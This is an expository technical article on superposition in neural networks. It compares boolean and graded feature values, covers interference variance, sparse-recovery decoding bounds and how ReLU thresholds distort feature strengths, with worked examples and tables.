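# Continuous and on/off feature values in neural networks that compute in superposition

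## Superposition and the two assumptions about feature values

A neural network uses superposition when it stores more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a text being a question or a photograph showing a dog. Each layer turns the input into a list of d numbers, the activations, which researchers treat as a point in d-dimensional space. Under the most common hypothesis, the network represents each feature as a direction in that space and fits in more features than dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, features interfere with each other. When one feature is present, a measurement along another feature's direction picks up a little of the first.

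The mathematical theory of superposition has two branches, which make different assumptions about feature values. The first covers storage, meaning how many features a layer can hold, and usually assumes that an active feature can have any strength between 0 and 1. The second covers computation, meaning what a network can do with stored features, such as test whether two of them occur together. Most proofs about computation allow only the values 0 (absent) and 1 (present). Features limited to these two values are called boolean, while features that are 0 when absent and can take a range of positive values when present are called graded. Theorems about boolean features may not hold for graded ones, so they may not apply to real language models, whose features are not necessarily boolean.

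### Directions, read-offs and interference

Written out, the hypothesis is that the activation vector a is a weighted sum of directions,

a = f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + … + f_mφ_m,

where m is the number of features, φᵢ is the direction of feature i (a vector of length 1) and fᵢ is the feature's value on the input at hand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out this picture in detail and added a caution: only the step from feature values to activations is linear. The feature itself may be a very complicated function of the input.

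A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more if small overlaps are allowed. The overlap of two directions is their inner product, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give the standard argument in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. If m directions are chosen at random, with every coordinate either +1/√d or −1/√d, all overlaps stay below μ in size with probability at least 1 − δ once d reaches (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)). For overlaps below 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 6,450 dimensions for a million directions and about 8,290 for a hundred million.

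Small overlaps add up, so superposition also depends on sparsity, meaning that only a small number k of the m features are active on any one input. Most sentences have nothing to do with dogs, for example, and any one sentence involves only a few subjects.

To recover the value of feature i, a later layer of the network, or a researcher with a probe, projects the activation vector on some direction rᵢ. The result is the read-off:

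rᵢ·a = (rᵢ·φᵢ) fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (rᵢ·φⱼ) fⱼ.

The term with fᵢ is the signal, and the sum over the other features is the interference, which can be positive (it inflates the estimate) or negative (it deflates it). Each piece of interference is an overlap multiplied by a strength, so the interference depends on what we assume about feature values. The obvious choice for rᵢ is φᵢ, but others are possible. Garg and colleagues draw a "cat" direction and a "happy" direction that are not perpendicular, and read "cat" along a third direction that is perpendicular to "happy", which removes the interference. When there are more features than dimensions, no choice of read-offs can remove the interference for all features at once.

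The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in two dimensions. The three feature directions lie at 120° to each other, so every pair has an overlap of −1/2. Each feature is read along its own direction, and the result goes through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The following table gives the read-offs for a few inputs.

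| Strengths of the three features | Read-offs | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.8, −0.4, −0.4 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.8, 0 | 0.6, 0.3, −0.9 | 0.6, 0.3, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When a single feature is active, recovery is exact at every strength, because all the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two features are active at full strength, the output for each is 0.5 instead of 1, but a threshold at 0.25 still identifies both. The triangle therefore works for boolean features, provided that no more than two are active together. It is less reliable for graded features. If one feature is at strength 0.4 and another is at full strength, the weaker one is lost, and the output is the same as for a single feature at 0.8. The activation vector still contains the information,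 since the read-offs differ before the ReLU, and a better decoder could use it. When all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and the vector is zero, just as it is for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

### Boolean, several-level, graded and signed values

Garg and colleagues define a feature as any function that assigns a number to a text, whether or not a model represents that function. This broad definition allows feature values to take several forms, each of which has examples in language.

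The feature "this sentence is a question" is naturally boolean. The depth of nesting at a given point in a bracketed expression is a whole number, starting from zero. How much a passage is about dogs is graded, since dogs may be absent, mentioned in passing, or the main subject. Sentiment is signed if a single number represents the whole range from hostile through neutral to warm, because the feature's value can then be positive or negative along its direction.

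A network can often represent the same property in more than one of these forms. Sentiment could be two graded features, one for warmth and one for hostility, each with its own direction. Nesting depth could be a set of boolean features ("at least one bracket open", "at least two"), though this would require more features in total and more of them active at once. Elhage and colleagues make the related point that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. Experiments are needed to determine which form a trained network uses, but the two theoretical models below each assume one.

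### The storage model of Elhage and colleagues

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether a small network trained by ordinary means would put features in superposition. They did not know the true features of any real network, so they generated artificial ones. Each feature xᵢ is 0 with probability S and is otherwise drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. They call the uniform distribution an arbitrary choice and say an exponential or power-law distribution would also be natural.

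The network compresses the m feature values to d numbers and then tries to restore them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions, and the network uses the same directions to read the features back. The bias b lets the network output the average value of a feature it does not store and, where b is negative, suppress small amounts of interference before the ReLU. Training minimises the squared difference between xᵢ and x′ᵢ, weighted by each feature's importance.

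For comparison, they trained the same network without the ReLU. This linear version always kept the d most important features and dropped the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when features were dense. As features became sparser, it began to store extra ones in overlapping directions, starting with the less important features. These often formed pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. The experiments used only 20 features in 5 dimensions or 80 features in 20 dimensions.

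The network in this model has to reproduce each feature's strength, but strong features matter much more than weak ones because the loss grows with the square of the error. A tenth of all active values lie below 0.1. If a network output zero for all of these and reproduced every other value perfectly, its loss on that feature would be only a thousandth of what it would be if it always output zero. Weak values are therefore common, but preserving them reduces the loss very little. The dynamic range, the ratio of the largest to the smallest strength that an active feature can take, has no upper limit here.

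### The boolean model of Hänni and colleagues

Storing features is of little use unless later layers can compute with them. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) asked how much a layer can compute when its inputs, its outputs or both are in superposition. Their activation vector is again a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, but every value is either 0 or 1. The vector is therefore the sum of the directions of the features that are present, and the dynamic range is 1.

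They also treat sparsity differently, setting a hard limit of at most k active features on any input they consider instead of using a probability. They weight all features equally, whereas Elhage and colleagues usually gave some more weight than others. They aim for a guarantee that holds on every permitted input, or on all but a negligible fraction, rather than minimising an average error as Elhage and colleagues did.

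Their central task, the universal AND (U-AND), is to take m boolean features and produce activations from which one can read whether both features in each pair are present. They prove that a single layer can do this with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. They then stack these layers to imitate boolean circuits, networks of logic gates in which every wire carries a 0 or a 1.

### Three definitions of linear representation

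Hänni and colleagues give three definitions, for boolean features, of what it means for activations to contain a feature in usable form.

A feature is linearly separable in the activations if some read-off direction gives a higher value on every input with the feature than on every input without it. The gap between these values can be arbitrarily small, which provably makes the definition too weak for computation. Two features can each be linearly separable even when no further layer of neurons can make their AND linearly separable.

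Features are ε-linearly represented if each has a read-off that differs from its true value by less than ε on every input:

|rᵢ·a(x) − fᵢ(x)| < ε for all i and all x.

Hänni and colleagues use this definition in their theorems. When ε is small, the read-offs are close to 0 for absent features and close to 1 for present ones, which leaves a wide gap that the next layer can use.

Features are ReLU-linearly represented if applying a ReLU to the read-offs gives nearly the right values on average. The error is the expected distance between the full list of true values and the full list of outputs, so the definition allows a rare large mistake. Hänni and colleagues attribute this notion to Elhage and colleagues, who trained networks toward a very similar goal.

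Of the three definitions, the ε-linear one carries over most easily to graded values, because its formula makes sense for any number fᵢ. Garg and colleagues use it for values between −1 and 1 and note that any bounded interval would work. In the plain storage model, the activations are a weighted sum of directions, so the error of a linear read-off is a linear function of the strengths. For a given set of possible active features, the error is largest in size when every strength is 0 or 1. A read-off that stays within ε on all boolean inputs with at most k active features therefore also stays within ε on all graded inputs with at most k active features. This argument fails if a non-linear step, such as a ReLU, comes between the feature values and the read-off.

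The meaning of ε does change when feature values are continuous. An error of 0.1 is 10% of a feature's value at full strength, but 100% of its value at strength 0.1.

The ReLU-linear definition also applies to graded features, but not to signed ones, because a ReLU cannot output a negative number. One would have to split each signed feature into a positive and a negative part. Elhage and colleagues used signed inputs in another experiment, where the network had to output the absolute value of each feature.

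Linear separability needs two classes, so for graded features it can only mean separating "absent" from "present at some strength". This is impossible under superposition if two features can be active together and an active feature can be arbitrarily weak. The empty input gives a read-off of zero (leaving out any constant bias), so every input with feature i active must give a positive read-off. If another feature j interferes negatively, an input with j and a weak enough i gives a negative read-off. If j interferes positively, j alone gives a higher read-off than a weak enough i alone, so no threshold separates the two inputs. Separability therefore requires zero interference, which m features in fewer than m dimensions cannot all have. Detecting graded features with a linear read-off and a threshold requires assuming that active features have some minimum strength.

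### Presence, strength and order

Someone using a read-off may want to know whether a feature is present, how strong it is to within ε, or only which of two feature values is larger. For boolean features, these aims nearly coincide. If each read-off has an error below 1/2, thresholding at 1/2 recovers the exact values, which are enough for all three aims. For graded features, a read-off can meet one of these aims without meeting the others.

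Even an accurate estimate of a feature's strength may not show whether the feature is active. If read-offs are accurate to within 0.1, a read-off of 0.08 might come from an inactive feature or from one active at 0.15. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, states that a threshold can separate active from inactive features if the smallest active strength is greater than the largest error on an inactive feature plus the largest error on an active one. His bounds on the estimation error don't require a minimum active strength and hold for any distribution of strengths of size at most 1. However, his numerical tests set every active feature to 1 by default, so they provide little evidence about weakly active features.

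If every read-off is within ε of the true strength, any two strengths that differ by at least 2ε keep their order. Preserving order is less demanding than preserving strength in one respect, because order can survive even when the read-offs are badly wrong. In the triangle above, when two features are active, their read-offs before the ReLU differ by exactly one and a half times the difference in their strengths, so the stronger feature always reads higher. The triangle does not always preserve order across inputs, however. A feature at 0.8 reads 0.3 when another feature is active at full strength, while the same feature at 0.4 reads 0.4 when it is alone.

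Many language models also use RMSNorm, a step between layers that rescales activations to a fixed length. As Vompa points out, this multiplies signal and interference by the same factor. The ranking of features on one input stays the same, but the factor varies between inputs, so a feature of the same strength can give different read-offs in different texts.

### Why the proofs use zeros and ones

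Restricting features to 0 and 1 makes several steps of the computational proofs possible. In the most basic step, a single neuron computes AND exactly: ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 in the other three cases. The neuron no longer computes AND when features take intermediate values, and AND has no obvious definition for inputs such as 0.6 and 0.3.

Logic on zeros and ones also needs only a small set of parts, because any boolean function of a few inputs is a weighted sum of ANDs. For example, "exactly one of x₁ and x₂" is x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂). Once a layer has computed the ANDs, a linear read-off can compute the other functions, and Hänni and colleagues use this to compute small circuits in a single layer. A general function of continuous inputs can't be written as a finite sum of this kind.

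Restricting features to boolean values matters most in deep networks, because each layer adds error that could grow exponentially over many layers. To prevent this, Hänni and colleagues add a layer between the computing layers to reduce the noise in the boolean features. This works because the permitted values are far apart, so a read-off of 0.97 must have come from a 1. If the feature were graded, 0.97 might be correct, or it might be a 0.9 with interference added, and the number alone is not enough to determine whether it needs correcting.

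The first limitation Hänni and colleagues list is that they study computation on binary features only. They think it plausible that features with continuous values, or with more than two discrete values, are common in real networks, and they recommend extending the theory to cover them. An earlier informal write-up of the same work allowed that most computations might be continuous. Its examples of likely boolean cases were circuits that detect particular pairs of words and induction heads, which are attention components that continue a repeated sequence. One reader replied that most computations are probably closer to continuous than to boolean, and doubted that even those two examples occur cleanly in language models, since induction heads do many other things and seem to respond partly to meaning. The reader also admitted to not having examined either case in detail in real models. By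 contrast, Garg and colleagues remark in passing that many common features may take binary values.

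## Interference when active features differ in strength

When a layer reads feature i along that feature's own direction, the read-off formula from the previous section reduces to

φᵢ·a = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ fⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ).

If all features are boolean, interference depends only on which ones are active. If they are continuous, a strong feature interferes with the others more than a weak one does, and a weak feature's own signal is smaller relative to the interference it receives.

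### The variance of the interference

Suppose the directions are random and unrelated to the strengths. The overlap of two random unit vectors in d dimensions is as likely to be positive as negative, and its square averages 1/d. To see this, turn the space so that one vector lies along the first axis. The overlap is then the first of the other vector's d coordinates, whose squares add up to 1. Overlaps with different features are uncorrelated, so the variances of the terms add:

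variance of the interference = (1/d) Σⱼ≠ᵢ fⱼ².

With k other features active, the variance is k/d if the features are boolean. If their strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, as in the storage model of Elhage and colleagues, the squared strength averages 1/3, so the variance is k/(3d).

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the full distribution of the read-offs for boolean features whose directions have normally distributed coordinates. Given the activation vector a, the read-offs of the inactive features are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance ‖a‖²/d, where ‖a‖ is the length of a. This result also holds for graded features, because it requires only that a doesn't depend on the directions of the inactive features. On average, the squared length of a equals the sum of the squared strengths, which gives the formula above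 again.

Random directions have close to the lowest possible average squared overlap. A bound that Shi and colleagues review implies that this average is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)) for m unit vectors in d dimensions. For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the minimum is 0.00099, against 0.001 for random directions. A trained network can still have less interference on real inputs than the formula predicts, because it can place the large overlaps between features that rarely occur together.

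### An example with 1,000 dimensions

If d = 1,000 and twelve features are active besides the one the layer reads, the standard deviation of the interference is √0.012 ≈ 0.110 for boolean features and √0.004 ≈ 0.063 for features with uniformly distributed strengths. Graded features interfere less here because most of them are weaker than 1.

A boolean feature reads about 0 when absent and about 1 when present. A cut-off at 0.5 is 4.6 standard deviations from both values. A normally distributed read-off exceeds its mean by that much about once in 400,000 trials, so a layer that stores 100,000 features would falsely detect one on about one input in four. It would miss a given present feature as rarely as it falsely detects a given absent one.

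With uniform strengths, a cut-off 4.6 standard deviations above zero lies at about 0.29. This is lower than 0.5, but now many active features are below it. About 29% of them have strengths under 0.29, and the layer misses that share. (Interference hardly changes the figure, since it lifts about as many active features over the cut-off as it pushes under.)

The 29% doesn't depend on d or k, because the two standard deviations always differ by a factor of √3. A cut-off as safe as the boolean 0.5 is therefore always 0.5/√3 ≈ 0.289. Widening the layer reduces the share of active features missed only if the cut-off is lowered as interference falls, rather than left in place for extra safety. With the cut-off held at 4.6 standard deviations, the missed share is inversely proportional to the square root of the width. Reducing it to 10% takes about 8,300 dimensions, and reducing it to 5% takes about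 33,000.

The comparison makes graded features look slightly better than they are, because the variance k/(3d) is an average over inputs. On some inputs, the twelve other features all happen to be fairly strong. Those inputs produce most of the false detections and make false detections several times more common than in the boolean case.

Multiplying every strength by the same factor does not change which features fall below the cut-off, because the signal, the interference and the cut-off are all multiplied by that factor too. For example, stretching the uniform distribution to run from 0 to √3 gives the same interference as boolean features and a cut-off at 0.5, and 29% of active strengths are still too low. This percentage depends on the shape of the distribution, in particular on how many strengths are small compared with the root mean square. The following table shows this for four distributions,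 again with twelve other active features in 1,000 dimensions and a cut-off at 4.6 standard deviations.

| Strength of an active feature | Standard deviation of interference | Cut-off | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.110 | 0.50 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Uniform from 0.5 to 1 | 0.084 | 0.38 | 0.6% |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.063 | 0.29 | 29% |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 0.155 | 0.71 | 50% |

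Graded features are almost as easy to detect as on/off ones if their strengths stay above half of the maximum. Weaker features are harder to detect, and the problem is worse when strengths follow an exponential distribution, which combines many weak values with a few very strong ones.

When strengths are uniform from 0 to 1, the missed 29% of active features account for only about 2.4% of the total squared strength, so missing them adds little squared error. Missing them matters much more if the network has to detect whether a feature is present at any strength.

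### Masking by strong features

Each active feature adds variance in proportion to the square of its strength, so a single feature of strength 10 adds as much as 100 features of strength 1. If one such feature joins the twelve in the example, which all have strength 1, the sum of squares rises from 12 to 112 and the standard deviation from 0.110 to 0.335. A cut-off at 4.6 standard deviations then lies at 1.53, above the strength of every feature except the strong one, which therefore masks the others. The layer would need about 9,300 dimensions instead of 1,000 to bring the cut-off back to 0.5.

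Theorists usually measure sparsity by counting active features, which ignores differences in strength. By that measure, the input in this example is sparse, with only thirteen active features. To account for strength, take a feature of strength f and divide the sum of the other features' squared strengths by f². The result is how many features of strength f would cause the same interference. For each feature of strength 1 in this example, it is 111, because the eleven others of strength 1 contribute 11 and the feature of strength 10 contributes 100.

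In models that use RMSNorm, a strong feature masks weaker ones by shrinking their read-offs, while the interference stays the same. The rescaling step brings the activation vector to length √d (leaving aside any learned weights), so the read-offs of inactive features have a standard deviation of 1 on every input. A fixed cut-off therefore gives about the same rate of false detections across inputs. In 1,000 dimensions, the read-off of a feature of strength 1 is about 9 after rescaling when twelve others of the same strength are active. Adding the feature of strength 10 lowers that read-off to about 3.

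If the same few features are always the strong ones, a network can avoid their interference by reading all other features along directions perpendicular to them, like the "cat" read-off that ignores "happy". This uses up one dimension for each strong feature. The method doesn't work if any of the m features may be the strong one on some input. A decoder then has to identify the strong feature, subtract its contribution and read the rest again. Greedy algorithms such as matching pursuit do this, but a single set of fixed read-offs cannot.

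### The weakest strength that a decoder can detect

Statisticians and engineers have studied the same problem under the name sparse recovery, or compressed sensing. They try to reconstruct a long vector of mostly zeros from far fewer linear measurements. The entries correspond to feature values and the measurements to the d dimensions of a layer. Finding only which entries are non-zero is called support recovery, and corresponds to detecting which features are active. The usual theory assumes random directions and adds independent noise to every measurement. In a network, the noise represents the part of the activation vector that the features don't account for.

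The decoder closest to a network layer is the one that Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2008), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery*, call maximum correlation. It reads every feature along its own direction and declares the k with the largest read-offs active, so it has to know k in advance. Their results depend on the minimum-to-average ratio, the smallest squared strength among the active features divided by the mean squared strength. It is 1 when all strengths are equal and approaches 0 when one is far weaker than the rest. For directions of length about 1 and noise of variance σ² in each dimension, their condition for success can be rearranged to

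f_min² > 8 ln(m − k) · (σ² + Σ fⱼ²/d),

where f_min is the smallest active strength. The bracket is the noise variance plus the interference variance from the formula above. With 100,000 features, the weakest active feature has to be about 9.6 times as strong as the standard deviation of the two combined. Removing all noise leaves the second term, so this decoder has a weakest detectable strength even when the activations are exact.

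They also simulated the decoder with 100 features, up to 20 of them active, in 25 to 1,000 dimensions, and ran 1,000 trials at each setting. The smallest squared strength ranged from a fifth of the average to the full average. The predicted boundary matched the settings at which the success rate dropped below about 99.5%.

The lasso is a more powerful decoder. It chooses the strengths that minimize the error in reproducing the activation vector plus a penalty of λ per unit of total strength. Wainwright (2006) showed in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* that, with random normal directions, the lasso almost surely finds the active features above 2k ln(m − k) + k + 1 dimensions and almost surely fails below that. The strengths don't appear in this threshold, but they must meet a separate condition. In his analysis of fixed directions, the penalty must be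 large enough to suppress the noise, and the weakest active strength must be much larger than the penalty.

The following table gives the results of both formulas for 100,000 features without noise. The formulas are exact only in the limit of many active features, so they give rough sizes when a dozen are active.

| Active features | Σf²/f_min² | Dimensions, k largest read-offs | Dimensions, lasso |
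|---|---|---|---|
| 12 at strength 1 | 12 | 1,100 | 290 |
| 12 at strength 1 and one at 10 | 112 | 10,300 | 310 |
| 12 with uniform strengths, the weakest at 1/13 | 676 | 62,000 | 290 |

The last row is typical when strengths are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, since the weakest of twelve active features then has an average strength of 1/13. Because the weakest of k features gets weaker as k grows, the width that read-offs need to find every active feature grows roughly as k³ rather than k. The difference in strengths hardly affects the lasso. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that the lasso's main advantage at low noise is that it can detect features far below the average power.

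In principle, one could try every possible set of k features and keep the one that best fits the activation vector. There are about 2 × 10⁵¹ ways to choose 12 features out of 100,000, so this search is useful only as a theoretical benchmark. If the feature directions are random and there is no noise, the search needs just k + 1 dimensions to find the right set, however unequal the strengths are. The activation vector therefore still contains the information about the weak features, and masking is a weakness of the decoder.

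Noise limits even this search. Wainwright (2007), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting*, assumed noise of variance 1 and directions whose coordinates also have variance 1, so the directions grow longer as dimensions are added. He proved that the exhaustive decoder succeeds once d exceeds a constant times the larger of k ln(m/k) and ln(m − k)/f_min². Every decoder fails if d is below another constant times ln(m/k)/f_min². Once the weakest strength, f_min, is small enough that the f_min² terms determine the necessary width, halving it quadruples that width.

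For directions of length 1, the lower bound of Fletcher and colleagues implies that exhaustive search fails at any width when the strength of the weakest active feature, f_min, is below about σ√(2 ln(m − k)). With 100,000 features, this threshold is 4.8 times σ, the noise in a single dimension. It doesn't depend on the strengths of the other features.

A layer of a trained network computes read-offs, adds a bias and applies a non-linear function, so it is much more like the first of these decoders than the lasso or the search. Elhage and colleagues make this comparison for their own model and conclude that the lower bounds of compressed sensing limit how much superposition it can achieve. This limit is loose for graded features, because it allows for a decoder that masking doesn't affect.

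### Two storage bounds from 2026

For a given set of strengths, the results so far hold for nearly all random choices of directions. Garg and colleagues studied a stronger condition, in which an ε-linear representation of real-valued features must work on every input with at most k of them active. They proved that a width of order k² ln(m)/ε² is enough and that, for fixed ε and sufficiently many features, a width of order (k²/ln k) · ln(m/k) is necessary. By contrast, a classical decoder that finds the solution with the smallest total strength recovers the values exactly with a width of order k ln(m/k).

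The sufficient width follows from choosing directions whose overlaps are all below ε/k, which keeps the interference below ε even if k overlaps have the same sign and every feature is at full strength. For 100,000 features, k = 12 and ε = 0.5, the formula for random directions given earlier gives about 31,800 dimensions, about thirty times as many as in the example above. More dimensions are needed because the overlaps on the worst input all have the same sign, so their sum grows like k, rather than like √k as it does on a typical input, where the signs are mixed.

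The proof of the necessary width shows that such a worst input exists whenever the layer is too narrow. The overlaps between read-off directions and feature directions form a matrix of rank at most d. A theorem of Noga Alon's implies that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere has a high rank. In a narrow layer, therefore, every group of about m/(4k) features must include a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result from graph theory, then implies that there is a single feature with which at least 2k others each interfere by more than ε/k. For at least k of them, the interference has the same sign, so turning on these k features at full strength pushes the error past ε.

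The worst input in this proof is boolean, so the bound covers graded features without a term for their dynamic range. The range still affects the width because it limits how large ε can be. To tell a feature of strength s from an absent one with a single threshold, ε must be at most s/2, so the sufficient width grows as 1/s². If the weakest active features have a tenth of full strength, the formula gives about 3.2 million dimensions instead of 31,800. This is far more than necessary for 100,000 features, because 100,000 dimensions are enough to give each feature its own perpendicular direction, with no interference. The necessary width also grows almost as fast as 1/ε², but the proof of this covers k = 12 and ε = 0.05 only if there are more than about 3.5 million features.

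In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) consider only boolean features. They use the storage model's decoder, with a bias and a ReLU after the read-offs, and ask whether the outputs are positive for exactly the active features. They restrict feature values to 0 and 1 because small non-zero values would make the task impossible. Their bound therefore applies only to a dynamic range of 1.

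If each feature is active independently with the same small probability, the decoder succeeds with high probability for up to about d/ln m active features, as long as the directions are spread evenly and have small overlaps. This agrees with the variance formula, since interference of √(k/d) must be small enough that none of the m features crosses a threshold at 1/2. The theorem's constants make the guaranteed number much smaller than d/ln m. For a million features in 10,000 dimensions, d/ln m is about 724, but with a failure rate of 1% the theorem covers an average of at most 49 active features, even if the largest overlap is as small as possible. If the outputs must also be within δ of the true values, the number of active features allowed falls roughly in proportion to δ².

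Success on every input with k active features is possible only when k is at most of order √d. The best directions for achieving this form an equiangular tight frame, a set of unit vectors whose overlaps all have the same size, like the triangle in the previous section. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the gap between typical and worst inputs with 50 features in 25 dimensions, where every overlap is +1/7 or −1/7. In their example, a cut-off at 6/7 correctly picks out the six active features, but success on all inputs is guaranteed only for up to three active features.

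Their argument extends easily to graded features with strengths between s and 1. In this frame, the readout of an absent feature can reach k/7 when k others with positive overlaps are at full strength, while the readout of an active feature at its weakest can fall to s − (k − 1)/7. A single cut-off can separate the two only if s is greater than (2k − 1)/7. Guaranteed detection therefore requires a minimum strength above 1/7 for one active feature, 3/7 for two and 5/7 for three. When features far outnumber dimensions, the largest k that guarantees detection on worst-case inputs falls roughly in proportion to s, so keeping k the same takes about 1/s² times the width. The sufficient width given by Garg and colleagues also grows as 1/s².

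### What it helps to know that values are binary

A decoder designed for boolean features has fewer possible inputs to tell apart than one designed for graded features. In the triangle, the input with no active features and the input with all three are the only two of the eight boolean inputs that share an activation vector. With graded features, many more inputs share one, because raising all three strengths by the same amount leaves the activation vector unchanged. In an example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, a dark red with red at 1/3 and no green or blue has the same representation as a salmon pink with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3.

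In the extreme case, a single dimension can hold any number of boolean features. For example, if four features have the values 1, 2, 4 and 8 along one axis when they are on, their sum identifies all sixteen combinations. This fails for graded features, because the first at full strength gives the same sum as the second at half strength. The boolean code also requires perfect precision and a highly nonlinear decoder. Shi and colleagues note that d coordinates of limited range and precision can distinguish only a limited number of messages, which grows exponentially with d.

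The strengths of active features add little information compared with their identities. Specifying which 12 of 100,000 features are active takes about 170 bits, and giving each of them one of ten strengths takes about 40 more. In the earlier examples, graded features needed far more extra capacity than this, because linear read-offs use the available precision poorly.

Restricting features to 0 and 1 does little to reduce the width that linear read-offs need on worst-case inputs. Garg and colleagues proved that recovering such features by applying a threshold to each read-off still requires a width of order (k²/ln k) · ln(m/k), the same bound as for approximating real values to within a fixed error. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function doesn't lower this bound. Boolean values do let the decoder be less accurate. An error just under 1/2 is enough to recover a boolean value exactly,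 whereas distinguishing eleven equally spaced values from 0 to 1 requires an error under 1/20. The sufficient width is proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error, so it is about a hundred times as large for the eleven values, unless there are so few features that giving each its own dimension takes less width.

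## What a ReLU threshold does to a graded value

The cut-offs in the previous section only decide whether a feature is present. A ReLU with a negative bias also imposes a cut-off, but it outputs a number that later layers can use as the feature's strength. A fixed rescaling can make that number correct for boolean features but not for graded ones.

### Negative and positive interference

As in the triangle from the first section, negative interference causes no error after a ReLU as long as only one feature is active at a time. Elhage and colleagues think this explains why the trained networks prefer arrangements with negative overlaps, such as opposite pairs.

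A plain ReLU leaves positive interference unchanged. A bias of −b lowers every read-off by b, so interference smaller than b becomes negative and the ReLU sets it to zero.

### The bias in a trained pentagon

Opposite pairs and the triangle have no positive overlaps, so they need no bias when one feature is active at a time. The pentagon needs one because neighbouring features overlap positively. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in two dimensions, with each feature active on 5% of inputs. The feature directions formed a regular pentagon, in which each feature has an overlap of about 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two. The networks learned a slightly negative bias, which cuts off the interference between neighbours, and feature vectors longer than 1, which compensate for the bias.

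The paper gives the compensating length as 1/(1 − b), but the model multiplies by W twice, once to store the features and once to read them, so the signal grows with the square of the length. If b is the strength at which a feature's output starts to rise above zero, a full-strength feature returns as exactly 1 when the length is 1/√(1 − b).

With boolean features and only one active at a time, the network could set b to 0.31 and make no errors. With strengths spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the same setting would delete 31% of active features and weaken most of the rest. For a regular pentagon, squared error is then lowest with b at about 0.2 and vectors of length 1.17, which gives about 70% less error than the best setting without a bias. A feature at strength 0.3 comes out at about 0.13, and one at full strength at about 1.09. Some of the interference from strong neighbours still gets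 through.

### How a bias distorts strengths

Without interference, a feature of strength x gives the output ReLU(x − b), which is 0 up to b and x − b above it. Every surviving value loses the same amount, so weak features lose a larger fraction of their strength than strong ones. Dividing the output by 1 − b returns a feature at full strength to exactly 1. At any other strength above b, the output still falls short by

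x − (x − b)/(1 − b) = b(1 − x)/(1 − b).

With b = 0.2, a feature at 0.5 comes out at 0.375. The shortfall is largest at the cut-off, where it equals b, and shrinks to zero at full strength. Features above the cut-off keep their order but not their proportions. For example, strengths of 0.3 and 0.6 become 0.125 and 0.5, so a feature that was twice as strong as another becomes four times as strong.

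A later layer can't correct this by adding a constant, because the constant would also raise the outputs of absent features. Rescaling also amplifies the interference on active features, by 25% when b = 0.2.

### Soft thresholding, hard thresholding and clipping

Statisticians call a ReLU with a bias "soft thresholding". Hard thresholding leaves a read-off unchanged if it is above the cut-off and replaces it with 0 otherwise. Clipping to {0, 1} outputs 1 above the cut-off and 0 below it. The following table gives each method's error (the output minus the true strength) for a cut-off of 0.2. The soft threshold's output is divided by 0.8.

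| Case | Soft | Hard | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent, interference 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Absent, interference 0.25 | +0.06 | +0.25 | +1 |
| Strength 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Strength 0.3 | −0.175 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Strength 0.5 | −0.125 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Strength 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strength 1, interference 0.1 | +0.125 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Squared error for uniform strengths, as a share of the total squared strength | 4% | 0.8% | 52% |
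| ReLUs per feature | 1 | 2, approximately | 2, approximately |

All three methods lose features below the cut-off. Hard thresholding is the most accurate for the features that remain, while soft thresholding makes the smallest error when interference pushes an absent feature just over the cut-off. Clipping is the only method that removes interference from active features, which is why Hänni and colleagues use a form of it in their noise-reducing layers. Clipping also erases all differences in strength. Moving its cut-off to 0.5 lowers its error in the uniform case from 52% to 25%, which is still far above the error of the other two methods.

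Any sum of ReLUs is continuous, so it can only approximate a jump. For a read-off z, two ReLUs can replace the jump in hard thresholding with a steep ramp of width w:

((b + w)/w) · ReLU(z − b) − (b/w) · ReLU(z − b − w).

With b = 0.2 and w = 0.02, the weights are 11 and −10, and the ramp multiplies any disturbance within it by 11. Clipping requires two ReLUs with weights 1/w and −1/w, so its slope at the same width is 50.

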